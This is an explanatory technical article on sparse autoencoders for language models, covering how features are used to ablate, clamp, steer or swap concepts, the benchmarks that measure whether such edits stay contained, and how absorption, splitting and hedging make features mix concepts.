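# Sparse autoencoder designs and how well their features support targeted edits

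## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how can it change a model's prediction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one. For each input, it produces a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number scales one fixed direction in the larger network's activity, and the sum of the scaled directions approximates the original activity. Researchers use SAEs to interpret a network, by checking which inputs make a given number nonzero, and to edit it, by changing one of the numbers during a run and observing the output. Most published work concerns language models, usually small ones with open weights.

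### Activations and superposition

A standard transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, and SAEs most often take these activations as input. In the small open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, the vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Changing an activation at an intermediate layer therefore changes the input to all later layers and can change the prediction.

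The individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no special status. Applying an invertible linear map to the vector and undoing it in the weights that read the vector would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Meaning seems to be represented by directions instead. For example, in learned word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

A space with 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model handles far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail, holds that networks store the extra concepts in directions that are only almost perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. However, they interfere with each other, so when one concept is present, others look slightly present too.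 This interference stays low as long as each concept is absent from most inputs, because then few concepts are present at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in toy networks trained on synthetic data. They trained one to represent five input properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, the network represented the two most important properties in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

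The superposition hypothesis is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things in InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. These results weaken the original motive for SAEs, but they matter less for editing because they concern neurons inside the layers, and the residual stream has no neurons to use in place of SAE features. Whether an edit works cleanly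 also doesn't depend on the theory that motivated training the SAE.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer, usually wider than its input. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each hidden unit:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a vector belonging to that unit and adds up the results, together with a constant c:

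x̂ = c + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large sample of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes activity in z, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, penalized the sum of the values, each multiplied by the length of its vector, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) states the loss with a count of the nonzero values. Many of the differences among SAE designs are in S and in what replaces ReLU.

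A feature (many papers say "latent") is one hidden unit together with its decoder direction fᵢ. The dictionary is the full set of directions, and its width n is the number of features. L0 is the average number of features active per token. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as past tense or positive sentiment. The loss has no term for concepts, so someone has to check after training whether a feature matches one.

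Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. L0 was below 300 in all three, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Width can overstate how many features are in use, since roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

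### Four kinds of edit

To make an edit, the experimenter runs the model on the prompt up to the chosen layer, computes z with the encoder, and changes one or more of its values. The later layers then run on the altered activation.

Ablation sets a feature to zero or, more mildly, to a reference average. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ablated a feature that fired on apostrophes. The logit for "s", which follows the apostrophe in words like "let's", fell the most. Ablation can also raise a prediction's probability. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". When Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, zeroed one feature, the probability rose to 0.403.

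Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value, usually given as a multiple of the highest value the feature reached on the SAE's training data. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet started to identify itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature that fired on errors in code. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program, and setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict what a faulty program would output if the bug were fixed.

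Interesting results typically required multiples of this size, outside the range seen in training, perhaps because related features are normally active together and the edit changes only one of them. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues chose several of these features because they had clear interpretations, and presented the effects as sample outputs. These demonstrations show that an edit can produce its intended effect, but they don't measure its side effects.

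Another edit adds a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation. Unlike clamping, which sets the feature to a chosen value, this changes the activation by the same amount whatever the feature's current value, and it doesn't need the encoder. "Steering" refers to both this edit and clamping a feature upwards.

Swapping exchanges the values of two features, so that one concept replaces another. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) illustrates this on an image generator. The prompt describes a brown-haired girl on a boat, and the edit replaces brown with blond in the sparse code without changing the prompt's text. A related edit, patching, replaces a feature's value with its value on a different prompt.

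### Why the reconstruction error goes back in

If we finish an edit by decoding the altered values and passing the result to the next layer, we replace x with an approximation, which itself makes the model's predictions worse. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, without making any edit, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at the time into a language model usually left it predicting text about as well as a model trained with under a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

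Replacing a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions can damage its performance even when the reconstruction score is high. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements and completes 68% of its simulated tasks. When they replaced the activations with unedited reconstructions, success fell to zero or nearly zero at three of the four layers they tried, although the reconstructions explained between 91% and 99.9% of the variance. OpenVLA picks each movement from a set of discrete steps, so small errors can shift it to a neighbouring step and then accumulate. A second robot model, which produces continuous movements, kept at least 95% success at every layer tested. The damage therefore depends on the network, and an experimenter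 who decodes the edited values directly cannot tell how much of the effect came from the edit and how much from reconstruction error.

The usual remedy is to keep the part that the SAE missed. Write the reconstruction error as e = x − x̂. After the edit changes x̂ into x̂′, the later layers receive

x′ = x̂′ + e = x + (x̂′ − x̂)

Every term that the edit doesn't change, including the constant c, cancels in the bracket, leaving only the change in the chosen feature's value times its decoder direction. With no edit, the model runs exactly as it did before. Templeton and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all work this way. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the same correction to image patches, with the stated aim of keeping reconstruction errors from blurring the intended change. If part of a concept lies in e, though, an ablation leaves that part there for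 later layers to use.

### An example in two dimensions

For example, a dictionary might have two features with unit-length decoder directions f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If the constant c is zero and the features have values 2 and 1 on some token, the reconstruction is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). If the true activation is (2.7, 0.9), the reconstruction error is (0.1, 0.1).

Ablating the first feature removes 2·(1, 0) from the activation and leaves (0.7, 0.9). Decoding the edited values without adding back the reconstruction error would have given (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the results of all four edits. For the clamp, we assume that the first feature's highest value in training was 3.

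| Edit | New activation | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate feature 1 | x − z₁f₁ | (0.7, 0.9) |
| Clamp feature 1 to twice its maximum, v = 6 | x + (v − z₁)f₁ | (6.7, 0.9) |
| Add direction 2 with strength s = 3 | x + s·f₂ | (4.5, 3.3) |
| Swap features 1 and 2 | x + (z₁ − z₂)(f₂ − f₁) | (2.3, 1.7) |

The two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Suppose a later layer measures the second concept by how far the activation extends along f₂. Before the ablation that reading is 2.7·0.6 + 0.9·0.8 = 2.34, and afterwards it is 0.7·0.6 + 0.9·0.8 = 1.14. The reading drops by about half even though the second feature's value is still 1. This is a collateral effect, a change in something the edit was not aimed at. If the directions were perpendicular, the ablation would not have changed the reading along f₂. Effects in real networks are harder to predict because later layers are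 nonlinear and may not read along decoder directions at all.

### An early success and its price

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues provided the first evidence that sparse features might suit editing. They used the indirect-object task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is Bob. They ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and saved the feature values at layer 11. Then they ran the original sentence and patched in the saved values for a growing set of features. An automated search over 50 examples ordered the features, putting first those that brought the output closest to that of the Vanessa run.

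For comparison, they did the same with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The sparse features reached a given closeness to the target output with fewer patches and a smaller total change to the activations. A dictionary trained with the sparsity penalty set to zero showed no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity caused it. However, the experiment covered only one narrow task in a model with 410 million parameters. The score measured how close the output came to the target on that task's sentences, so it would not have detected damage to concepts those sentences did not involve.

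Dictionaries trained with a heavier sparsity penalty also reconstructed the activations less accurately, and even their best set of patches left the output further from the target. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, the number of active features traded off smoothly against the unexplained variance, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice of penalty.

Later designers mostly tried to improve that trade-off by lowering the reconstruction error at a given L0. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that reconstruction and sparsity together are only a proxy for interpretability, and that they had no principled way to weigh one against the other. The proxy is even less direct for editing, because neither term of the loss involves an edit. A new penalty or activation function could lower the error at every L0 without changing the collateral effects of each ablation. It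 is therefore an open question whether any of these designs also makes edits cleaner by producing modular features. Editing a modular feature changes that feature's concept in a predictable way and changes little else.

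## What would make a feature modular, and how is that measured?

The idea of modularity comes from research on cause and effect, which treats the world as a set of mechanisms, each producing one variable from its causes. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as stated in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing some gives no information about the rest. The variables can still be correlated. In a set of product reviews, for example, the past tense may be more common in negative reviews, but a writer can change a sentence to the present tense without making it more positive.

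In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs against this principle by steering the feature for one concept and measuring whether other concepts changed. A fully modular feature must be active when its concept is present and inactive otherwise (detection). Editing it must change only that concept (containment) and have the same effect in every context (consistency).

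A feature can meet one of these demands and fail another. It might be active only on past-tense verbs while its decoder direction overlaps with the one that later layers use for sentiment, so editing tense also changes sentiment. Or its edits might affect only tense, but push towards the past in a story and towards the present in a dialogue. Measures of detection can't establish containment or consistency, because they rely only on observation, which can't show what an edit would change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard example of this limit. The number of storks is a reasonable predictor of birth rates in Europe, but changing it would not change the birth rate.

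### Measuring detection without making an edit

The simplest measures need texts with known concept labels. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is calculated by finding the feature that correlates most strongly with each concept's label, then averaging these correlations. Mueller and colleagues first split any concept with several values, such as positive, neutral and negative sentiment, into separate yes-or-no labels. An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a feature that tracks it exactly, apart from scale. A lower value is harder to interpret because the features could mix concepts or the concepts could be spread over many features.

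Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use four scores that separate these cases. They train a probe (a simple classifier or regression) to predict each concept from all the features. They record R(i, j), the importance of feature i for predicting concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept sum to 1.

Disentanglement measures whether a feature matters for only one concept. For K concepts, let P(i, j) be feature i's importance for concept j as a share of its importance for all concepts. Then

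D(i) = 1 + Σⱼ P(i, j) · log P(i, j), with logarithms to base K.

The score is 1 if all of the feature's importance goes to one concept and 0 if it is spread evenly. With four concepts, a feature that matters equally for only two of them scores 0.5. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important features. Mueller and colleagues print the formula with R in place of P. Taken literally, that version gives nearly 1 to any feature that is almost useless for every concept, and a large dictionary has many such features.

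Completeness runs the other way and measures whether a concept depends on only one feature:

C(j) = 1 + Σᵢ R(i, j) · log R(i, j), with logarithms to base L, the number of features.

The logarithm's base affects comparisons between dictionaries of different widths. A concept spread evenly over ten features scores 0.5 in a dictionary of 100 features and 0.75 in a dictionary of 10,000, even though it is split the same way.

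Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error, so it measures whether the features contain the concept. Explicitness measures how simple the probe can be. Eastwood and colleagues train probes of increasing capacity, plot their error against capacity, and take the area between this curve and the lowest error reached. Explicitness is 1 minus the ratio of that area to the area for a reference case in which the error falls in a straight line. It equals 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other.

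High informativeness and explicitness are weak evidence of modularity. If every feature were an equal mixture of all the concepts, a linear probe could still unmix them perfectly, and both scores would be 1 while disentanglement was 0. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if all four scores are 1 and there are as many features as concepts, each feature equals one concept up to its sign. The proof doesn't apply directly to SAEs, which have thousands more features than any test has labeled concepts. Even where it applies, it covers what the features represent, not how later layers respond to an edit.

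These scores can also be misleading measures of detection. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial features whose relation to the concepts was set by hand. When the concepts were strongly correlated, MCC approached 1 even for features that mixed all the concepts. For another set of mixed features, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features per concept grew from 1.5 to 10.

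MCC can also be high by chance, since it uses the best match among many features. On pure noise it reached 0.83 when there were half as many features as samples. But the number of samples matters much more than this ratio suggests. Joshi and colleagues derive a chance level of roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m features and n samples. With 16,000 features and 1,007 sentences, the size of Mueller and colleagues' test set, that is only about 0.14. Mueller and colleagues also scored a randomly initialized SAE, a comparison close to the noise baseline that Joshi and colleagues recommend.

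Detection can also be measured without labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes an automated interpretability score, for which a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Features that are easy to describe score well, regardless of their effects.

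### Steering one concept and measuring the others

To measure containment, Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar, so each came labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). For each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most and clamped it to five times its highest training value, keeping the reconstruction error. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept changed. Log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, have no upper limit, so they can still show a large increase when p is already near 1 and can hardly rise.

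Write S(i, j) for the change in concept j when the experimenter steers the feature for concept i. Two ratios summarize the results:

selectivity of feature i = |S(i, i)| / Σ |S(i, j)|, summing over all other concepts j

independence of concept i = |S(i, i)| / Σ |S(j, i)|, summing over all other concepts j

Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own concept with its effects on other concepts. Independence compares a concept's response to its own feature with its responses to the features of other concepts. Both measures exclude other values of the same concept, because making a text more positive necessarily makes it less negative.

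For example, suppose we steer three features and measure these changes in log-odds:

| Steered feature | Past tense | Positive sentiment | Science domain | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Science domain | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Independence | 1.67 | 3.75 | 1.0 | |

For past tense, selectivity is 2.0/(0.5 + 0.5) = 2.0 and independence is 2.0/(1.0 + 0.2) = 1.67. Both measures divide the intended effect by the unintended effects alone, so they can exceed 1 and have no upper limit. A selectivity of 1 would mean the feature changes the other concepts, taken together, as much as its own. A selectivity of 2.0 means two thirds of the total change falls on the target.

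All three features are equally selective, but the concepts differ a lot in independence. The science feature's effect is so weak that the combined side effects of the other two features on the science domain are just as large. Editing only science would be reasonably clean, but someone who also edits tense and sentiment would have trouble keeping the domain fixed.

Selectivity does not depend on how strong a feature is, because dividing its whole row by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, but the same division would cut the concept's independence to a hundredth of its value. Because the formulas use absolute values, a feature that pushed its concept in the wrong direction would score just as well. Adding concepts to a test can only lower the scores or leave them as they are, so results from tests with four and forty concepts are not comparable.

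Mueller and colleagues also measured additivity, which they call disjointness. Two edits are additive if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. In the example, steering tense and sentiment at once should change the past-tense log-odds by 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. They summarized many such pairs with R², which is 1 when the sums predict the combined effects perfectly. Additivity makes it possible to predict the effect of a combination from the effect of each edit alone, but it doesn't measure containment. In the example, the two edits could be perfectly additive even though the sentiment feature has a side effect of 1.0 on tense. Mueller and colleagues found features that were additive without being selective.

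### Measuring stability and collateral spread without concept labels

Averages over many sentences can hide how much a feature's effect varies from one sentence to the next. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured this variation by adding a feature's decoder direction to the activation at the last token of each Wikipedia passage and recording the change in every logit as a vector. The passages included some where the feature was highly active, some chosen at random, and some where it was nearly or entirely inactive. Stability is the average cosine between each passage's vector and the mean vector over all passages.

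Stability has a signed version and an absolute version, which drops the cosine's sign. Suppose a feature has the same effect in two passages and exactly the opposite effect in a third. The cosines with the mean effect are 1, 1 and −1, so signed stability is 0.33, while absolute stability is 1, the maximum. The signed version is the right one if an edit should do the same thing everywhere. Duan's main evaluation of feature selection used the absolute version.

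Duan's measure of side effects uses a second SAE at a later layer. It counts how many features in a fixed panel there change by more than 0.05, averages the count over passages, and divides by the average size of the logit change:

collateral spread per unit of effect = average number of later features changed / average length of the logit change

Dividing the number of later features changed by the logit effect keeps weak features from scoring well just because they do very little. A feature that changes 12 later features and has a logit effect of 4 scores 3. A feature that changes only 3 later features but has a logit effect of 0.5 scores 6, which is worse.

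Neither of Duan's measures needs concept labels, so both work for any feature in a dictionary, but they don't test whether the effect matches the concept a person has in mind. The collateral count includes every later feature that changes, so if a past-tense feature at one layer feeds a past-tense feature at the next, the intended effect counts as collateral.

### Removing a concept from a classifier

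Other measures set the SAE a task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced two that use ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates a method in which a person picked out the features to delete. With short biographies, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It learns to rely on gender as well as profession.
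2. Train a separate probe for gender. Rank the SAE's features by how much they contribute to it: the dot product of the decoder direction with the probe's weights, times the difference in the feature's average value between the two genders.
3. Set the top features to zero, and apply the profession classifier to the SAE's output.
4. Measure its accuracy on a balanced set with all four combinations of gender and profession.

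The score is the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession − accuracy before)

If ablation raised accuracy from 65% to 80%, and the directly trained classifier reached 95%, the score would be 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the test to datasets without a built-in correlation, such as biographies of dentists, architects and attorneys. The experimenter trains a probe for each class, ablates the features that contribute most to one class, and measures the accuracy of all the probes. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If ablating each class's features lowered its own probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, TPP would be 0.28. The 2024 version used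 maxima where *SAEBench* uses averages, and the printed formulas for both subtract in the reverse order, which makes a good result negative.

*SAEBench* usually ablates 20 features at a time by setting them to zero. Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation over steering because steering a few important features can change a model's behavior even when the concept is spread over many others. Ablation removes a concept only if the experimenter has found all of its features. SCR and TPP therefore measure whether a small group of features holds all of one concept and little of the others. A good score doesn't show that any single feature in the group is modular.

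Both tests also measure effects only at the SAE's own layer. Because the classifiers are linear, zeroing a feature changes a classifier's raw score by an amount that depends only on the feature's value and the dot product of its decoder direction with the classifier's weights. The tests are fast because they don't run the rest of the language model, but this also means they can't detect side effects that arise in later layers.

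### Changing one fact about Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures containment using the model's answers. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. To test features that supposedly represent a city's continent, the experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", saves the features' values, and patches them into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from Europe to Asia, while the completion of "People in Paris speak" should still be French under the same patch.

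The Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes to the new value. The Iso score is the share in which another attribute keeps its old value, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two. An edit that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1, and an edit that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's has the reverse. Both average 0.5, so only scores above 0.5 indicate that the edit separates the targeted attribute from the others.

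Huang and colleagues hold out a quarter of the cities, or a quarter of the prompt templates, for the final test, so RAVEL also partly tests consistency. A perfect score may be unattainable, because a model may not store some attributes separately. For example, a city's country determines its continent, and it isn't clear that a model should be able to put Paris in Japan and leave it in Europe. *SAEBench* runs RAVEL without adding back the reconstruction error, because doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02. Its RAVEL scores therefore combine the effect of the edit with any damage from imperfect reconstruction.

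### Rating steered text

The AxBench steering score comes closest to how people would use steering in practice. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts at a time from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept they steered the model while it answered ten everyday instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I), and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

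steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A rating of 0 on any point makes the whole score 0. An answer rated 2 for the concept and 1 each for instruction and fluency scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, compared with an ordinary mean of 1.33. An answer that ignores the concept but is otherwise perfect scores 0, though its ordinary mean would also be 1.33. Wu and colleagues tried several steering strengths, picked the best one on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. The measure is still in use. *Steering LLMs?* applies it with 20 instructions per feature. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it for steering and the automated interpretability score for detection, treating steering and detection as separate properties.

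The instruction and fluency ratings detect general damage, such as the repeated tokens that very strong steering produces, but they would miss a specific side effect. If steering towards bridges also made every answer more cheerful, the text could still be fluent and relevant, and the score would not fall.

### How many features does an edit need?

All of these tests except Duan's require someone to match features to concepts. An earlier test by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, avoids this step. It measures what they called sparse controllability, or how many features must change to make a given edit. They ran GPT-2 Small on the same indirect-object task as Cunningham and colleagues, and edited one attribute at a time, such as the recipient's name or the order of the names.

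The test compares the model's activation on the original sentence with its activation on a sentence that differs only in the chosen attribute. A search then picks at most k features to remove from the original activation or add from the other one, with the goal of making the original as close as possible to the other. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable, so the search is greedy. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it would with the whole activation replaced.

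An edit could succeed trivially by replacing nearly everything, so Makelov and colleagues also measured its size. They gave each active feature a weight, equal to its share of the reconstruction:

weight(i) = zᵢfᵢ · (x̂ − c) / ‖x̂ − c‖²

The weights add up to 1, and the size of an edit is the total weight of the features it removes. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the features have weights 0.70 and 0.30, so ablating the first would remove most of the reconstruction.

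For comparison, they built a supervised dictionary by averaging. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the mean activation over sentences where that is true, minus the mean over all sentences. Swapping one such direction for another gave the right prediction more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on sentences from the task could edit the order of the names, and to a small extent the recipient, by changing up to six features. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more, and their edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at random values.

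That is a poor result for general-purpose SAEs, although these were early ReLU models that the researchers had not tuned exhaustively, and the test covered one task in a small model. The test is lenient in letting the search pick different features for every sentence, so a dictionary could pass without having any feature that consistently controls the recipient's name.

### Which demands each measure covers

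| Measure | Detection | Containment | Consistency | Method of choosing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | yes | no | no | highest correlation with the concept |
| Disentanglement and completeness | yes | no | no | none; a probe uses all features |
| Selectivity and independence | no | yes | no | highest correlation with the concept |
| Additivity | no | no | partly | highest correlation with the concept |
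| Stability | no | no | yes | sampling, without concepts |
| Collateral spread | no | partly | no | sampling, without concepts |
| SCR and TPP | partly | at one layer | no | contribution to a probe |
| RAVEL | no | yes | partly | a classifier or a trained mask |
| AxBench steering score | no | general damage only | partly | published labels |
| Sparse controllability | no | partly | no | a new search for each sentence |

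The method of choosing features, shown in the last column, also affects the results. A low score can mean that the dictionary has no modular feature for a concept, or that the method missed it. In their version of RAVEL, Huang and colleagues chose features with a linear classifier, while the *SAEBench* version trains a mask on 7,000 examples to do well on both Cause and Iso. The same SAE could therefore get different scores from the two versions.

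## Why does standard training produce features that mix or split concepts?

The SAE loss is lower when reconstruction is more accurate and fewer features are active. When concepts tend to occur together, a dictionary of mixed features can have a lower loss than a dictionary with one feature per concept. In those cases, better optimization makes the features less modular.

### Absorption in a toy model

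Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this with artificial data built from known concepts. They represented four concepts as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, and each input was the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all four perfectly.

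The next experiment changed only one thing. The second, more specific concept still appeared in 5% of inputs, but only where the first, more general one was also present. Language has many such pairs. For example, the word "short" always has the property of starting with S. This change produced absorption, in which the general concept's feature no longer fired when the specific concept was present. The specific concept's feature fired alone, and its decoder direction had become the sum of both concepts' directions.

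The table shows what training gains, counting only the features for these two concepts:

| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| General only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| General and specific | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Reconstruction is perfect either way. To see why, write g for the general concept's direction and h for the specific one's. Let the general feature's encoder weights be g − δh and the specific feature's decoder direction be h + δg, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On the input g + h, the general feature has the value 1 − δ and the specific feature has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

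(1 − δ)g + (h + δg) = g + h

whatever δ is. The feature values add up to 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ on average, so every increase in δ lowers the penalty. If the penalty also multiplies each value by the length of its decoder vector, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, full absorption saves about 0.03 instead of 0.05, which is still a gain. With independent concepts, three quarters of the inputs containing the second concept would lack the first, and a merged direction would reconstruct those badly.

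*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, gives conditions under which the lowest-loss solution recovers the correct features, and absorption appears only where training gets stuck in a worse solution. If this result held generally, a better optimizer would eliminate absorption, but it would not do so in the toy model, where the absorbed solution has lower loss than the correct one.

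### Editing an absorbed concept

On an input that contains both concepts, absorption changes the result of most edits:

| Edit on the input g + h | Result without absorption | Result with full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the general feature | h | g + h |
| Ablate the specific feature | g | 0 |
| Clamp the general feature to 1 | g + h | 2g + h |
| Add the general feature's direction once | 2g + h | 2g + h |

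When a specific feature absorbs a general one, ablating the general feature does nothing on inputs where its value is already zero, and ablating the specific feature removes both concepts. The general feature can still be good for steering, because its decoder direction is still correct.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. One of its Gemma Scope SAEs has a feature that fires on most tokens starting with S, but on "short" a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the concept. When the model had to name the word's first letter, ablating the "short" feature hurt the correct answer far more than ablating any other. The effect vanished once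 they removed the probe's direction from that feature. Someone who ablated the main feature to erase "starts with S" would therefore miss "short" and notice only by testing that word.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

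Absorption can also be partial, and it doesn't need a strict hierarchy. In a variant of the toy model, the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature then had a value of 1.00 when its concept appeared alone and 0.67 when both were present. Ablating the feature when both are present would remove only part of the general concept.

### Composition and splitting

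Absorption requires one concept to imply another, at least most of the time, but composition can merge independent concepts. Suppose every input shows a red, green or blue shape that is a circle, a square or a triangle. A dictionary with one feature per color and one per shape needs six features, two of which are active at a time. A dictionary with one feature per combination, such as "red square", needs nine, but only one is active at a time. A sparsity penalty favors the second dictionary if the SAE is wide enough to hold it. In the toy model with independent concepts, the SAE had no spare features for combinations.

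With the nine-feature dictionary, ablating "red square" removes the shape along with the color, and no single feature controls redness. Swapping "red square" for "blue square" changes only the color, because both features include the square. But the experimenter needs a different pair of features for each shape, and removing red from all inputs requires ablating three features.

Splitting spreads one concept over several features. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe that used both features identified the letter clearly better than a probe limited to one. Ablating only one of them leaves the concept in place for the other group of tokens. Splitting is usually easier to fix than absorption, because both features are visibly about the letter L and the experimenter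 can edit them together. With absorption, the missing cases are in features that seem to be about something else, such as the word "short".

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse with width, but smaller dictionaries cause a different problem, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single feature on two perpendicular concepts, where the second appeared in 20% of the inputs that contained the first and never without it. The feature contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first, when it should have represented only the first.

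The feature includes some of h because this lowers the squared error. Suppose the feature has the value 1 whenever g is present, and its direction is g + th. The average error on those inputs is 0.8t² + 0.2(1 − t)², which is 0.20 for the pure direction (t = 0) and 0.16 at t = 0.2. The trained SAE could also vary the feature's value, which allows a slightly larger share of h. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in this case, since adding h to the feature doesn't make it fire more often. When the two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature included a negative amount of the second concept.

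Every edit of a hedged feature affects both concepts. Ablating it when only g is present also subtracts about a quarter of h, which pushes h below zero. Steering with four units of g also adds about one unit of h. The experimenter can't compensate by editing a feature for h, because the autoencoder has no such feature.

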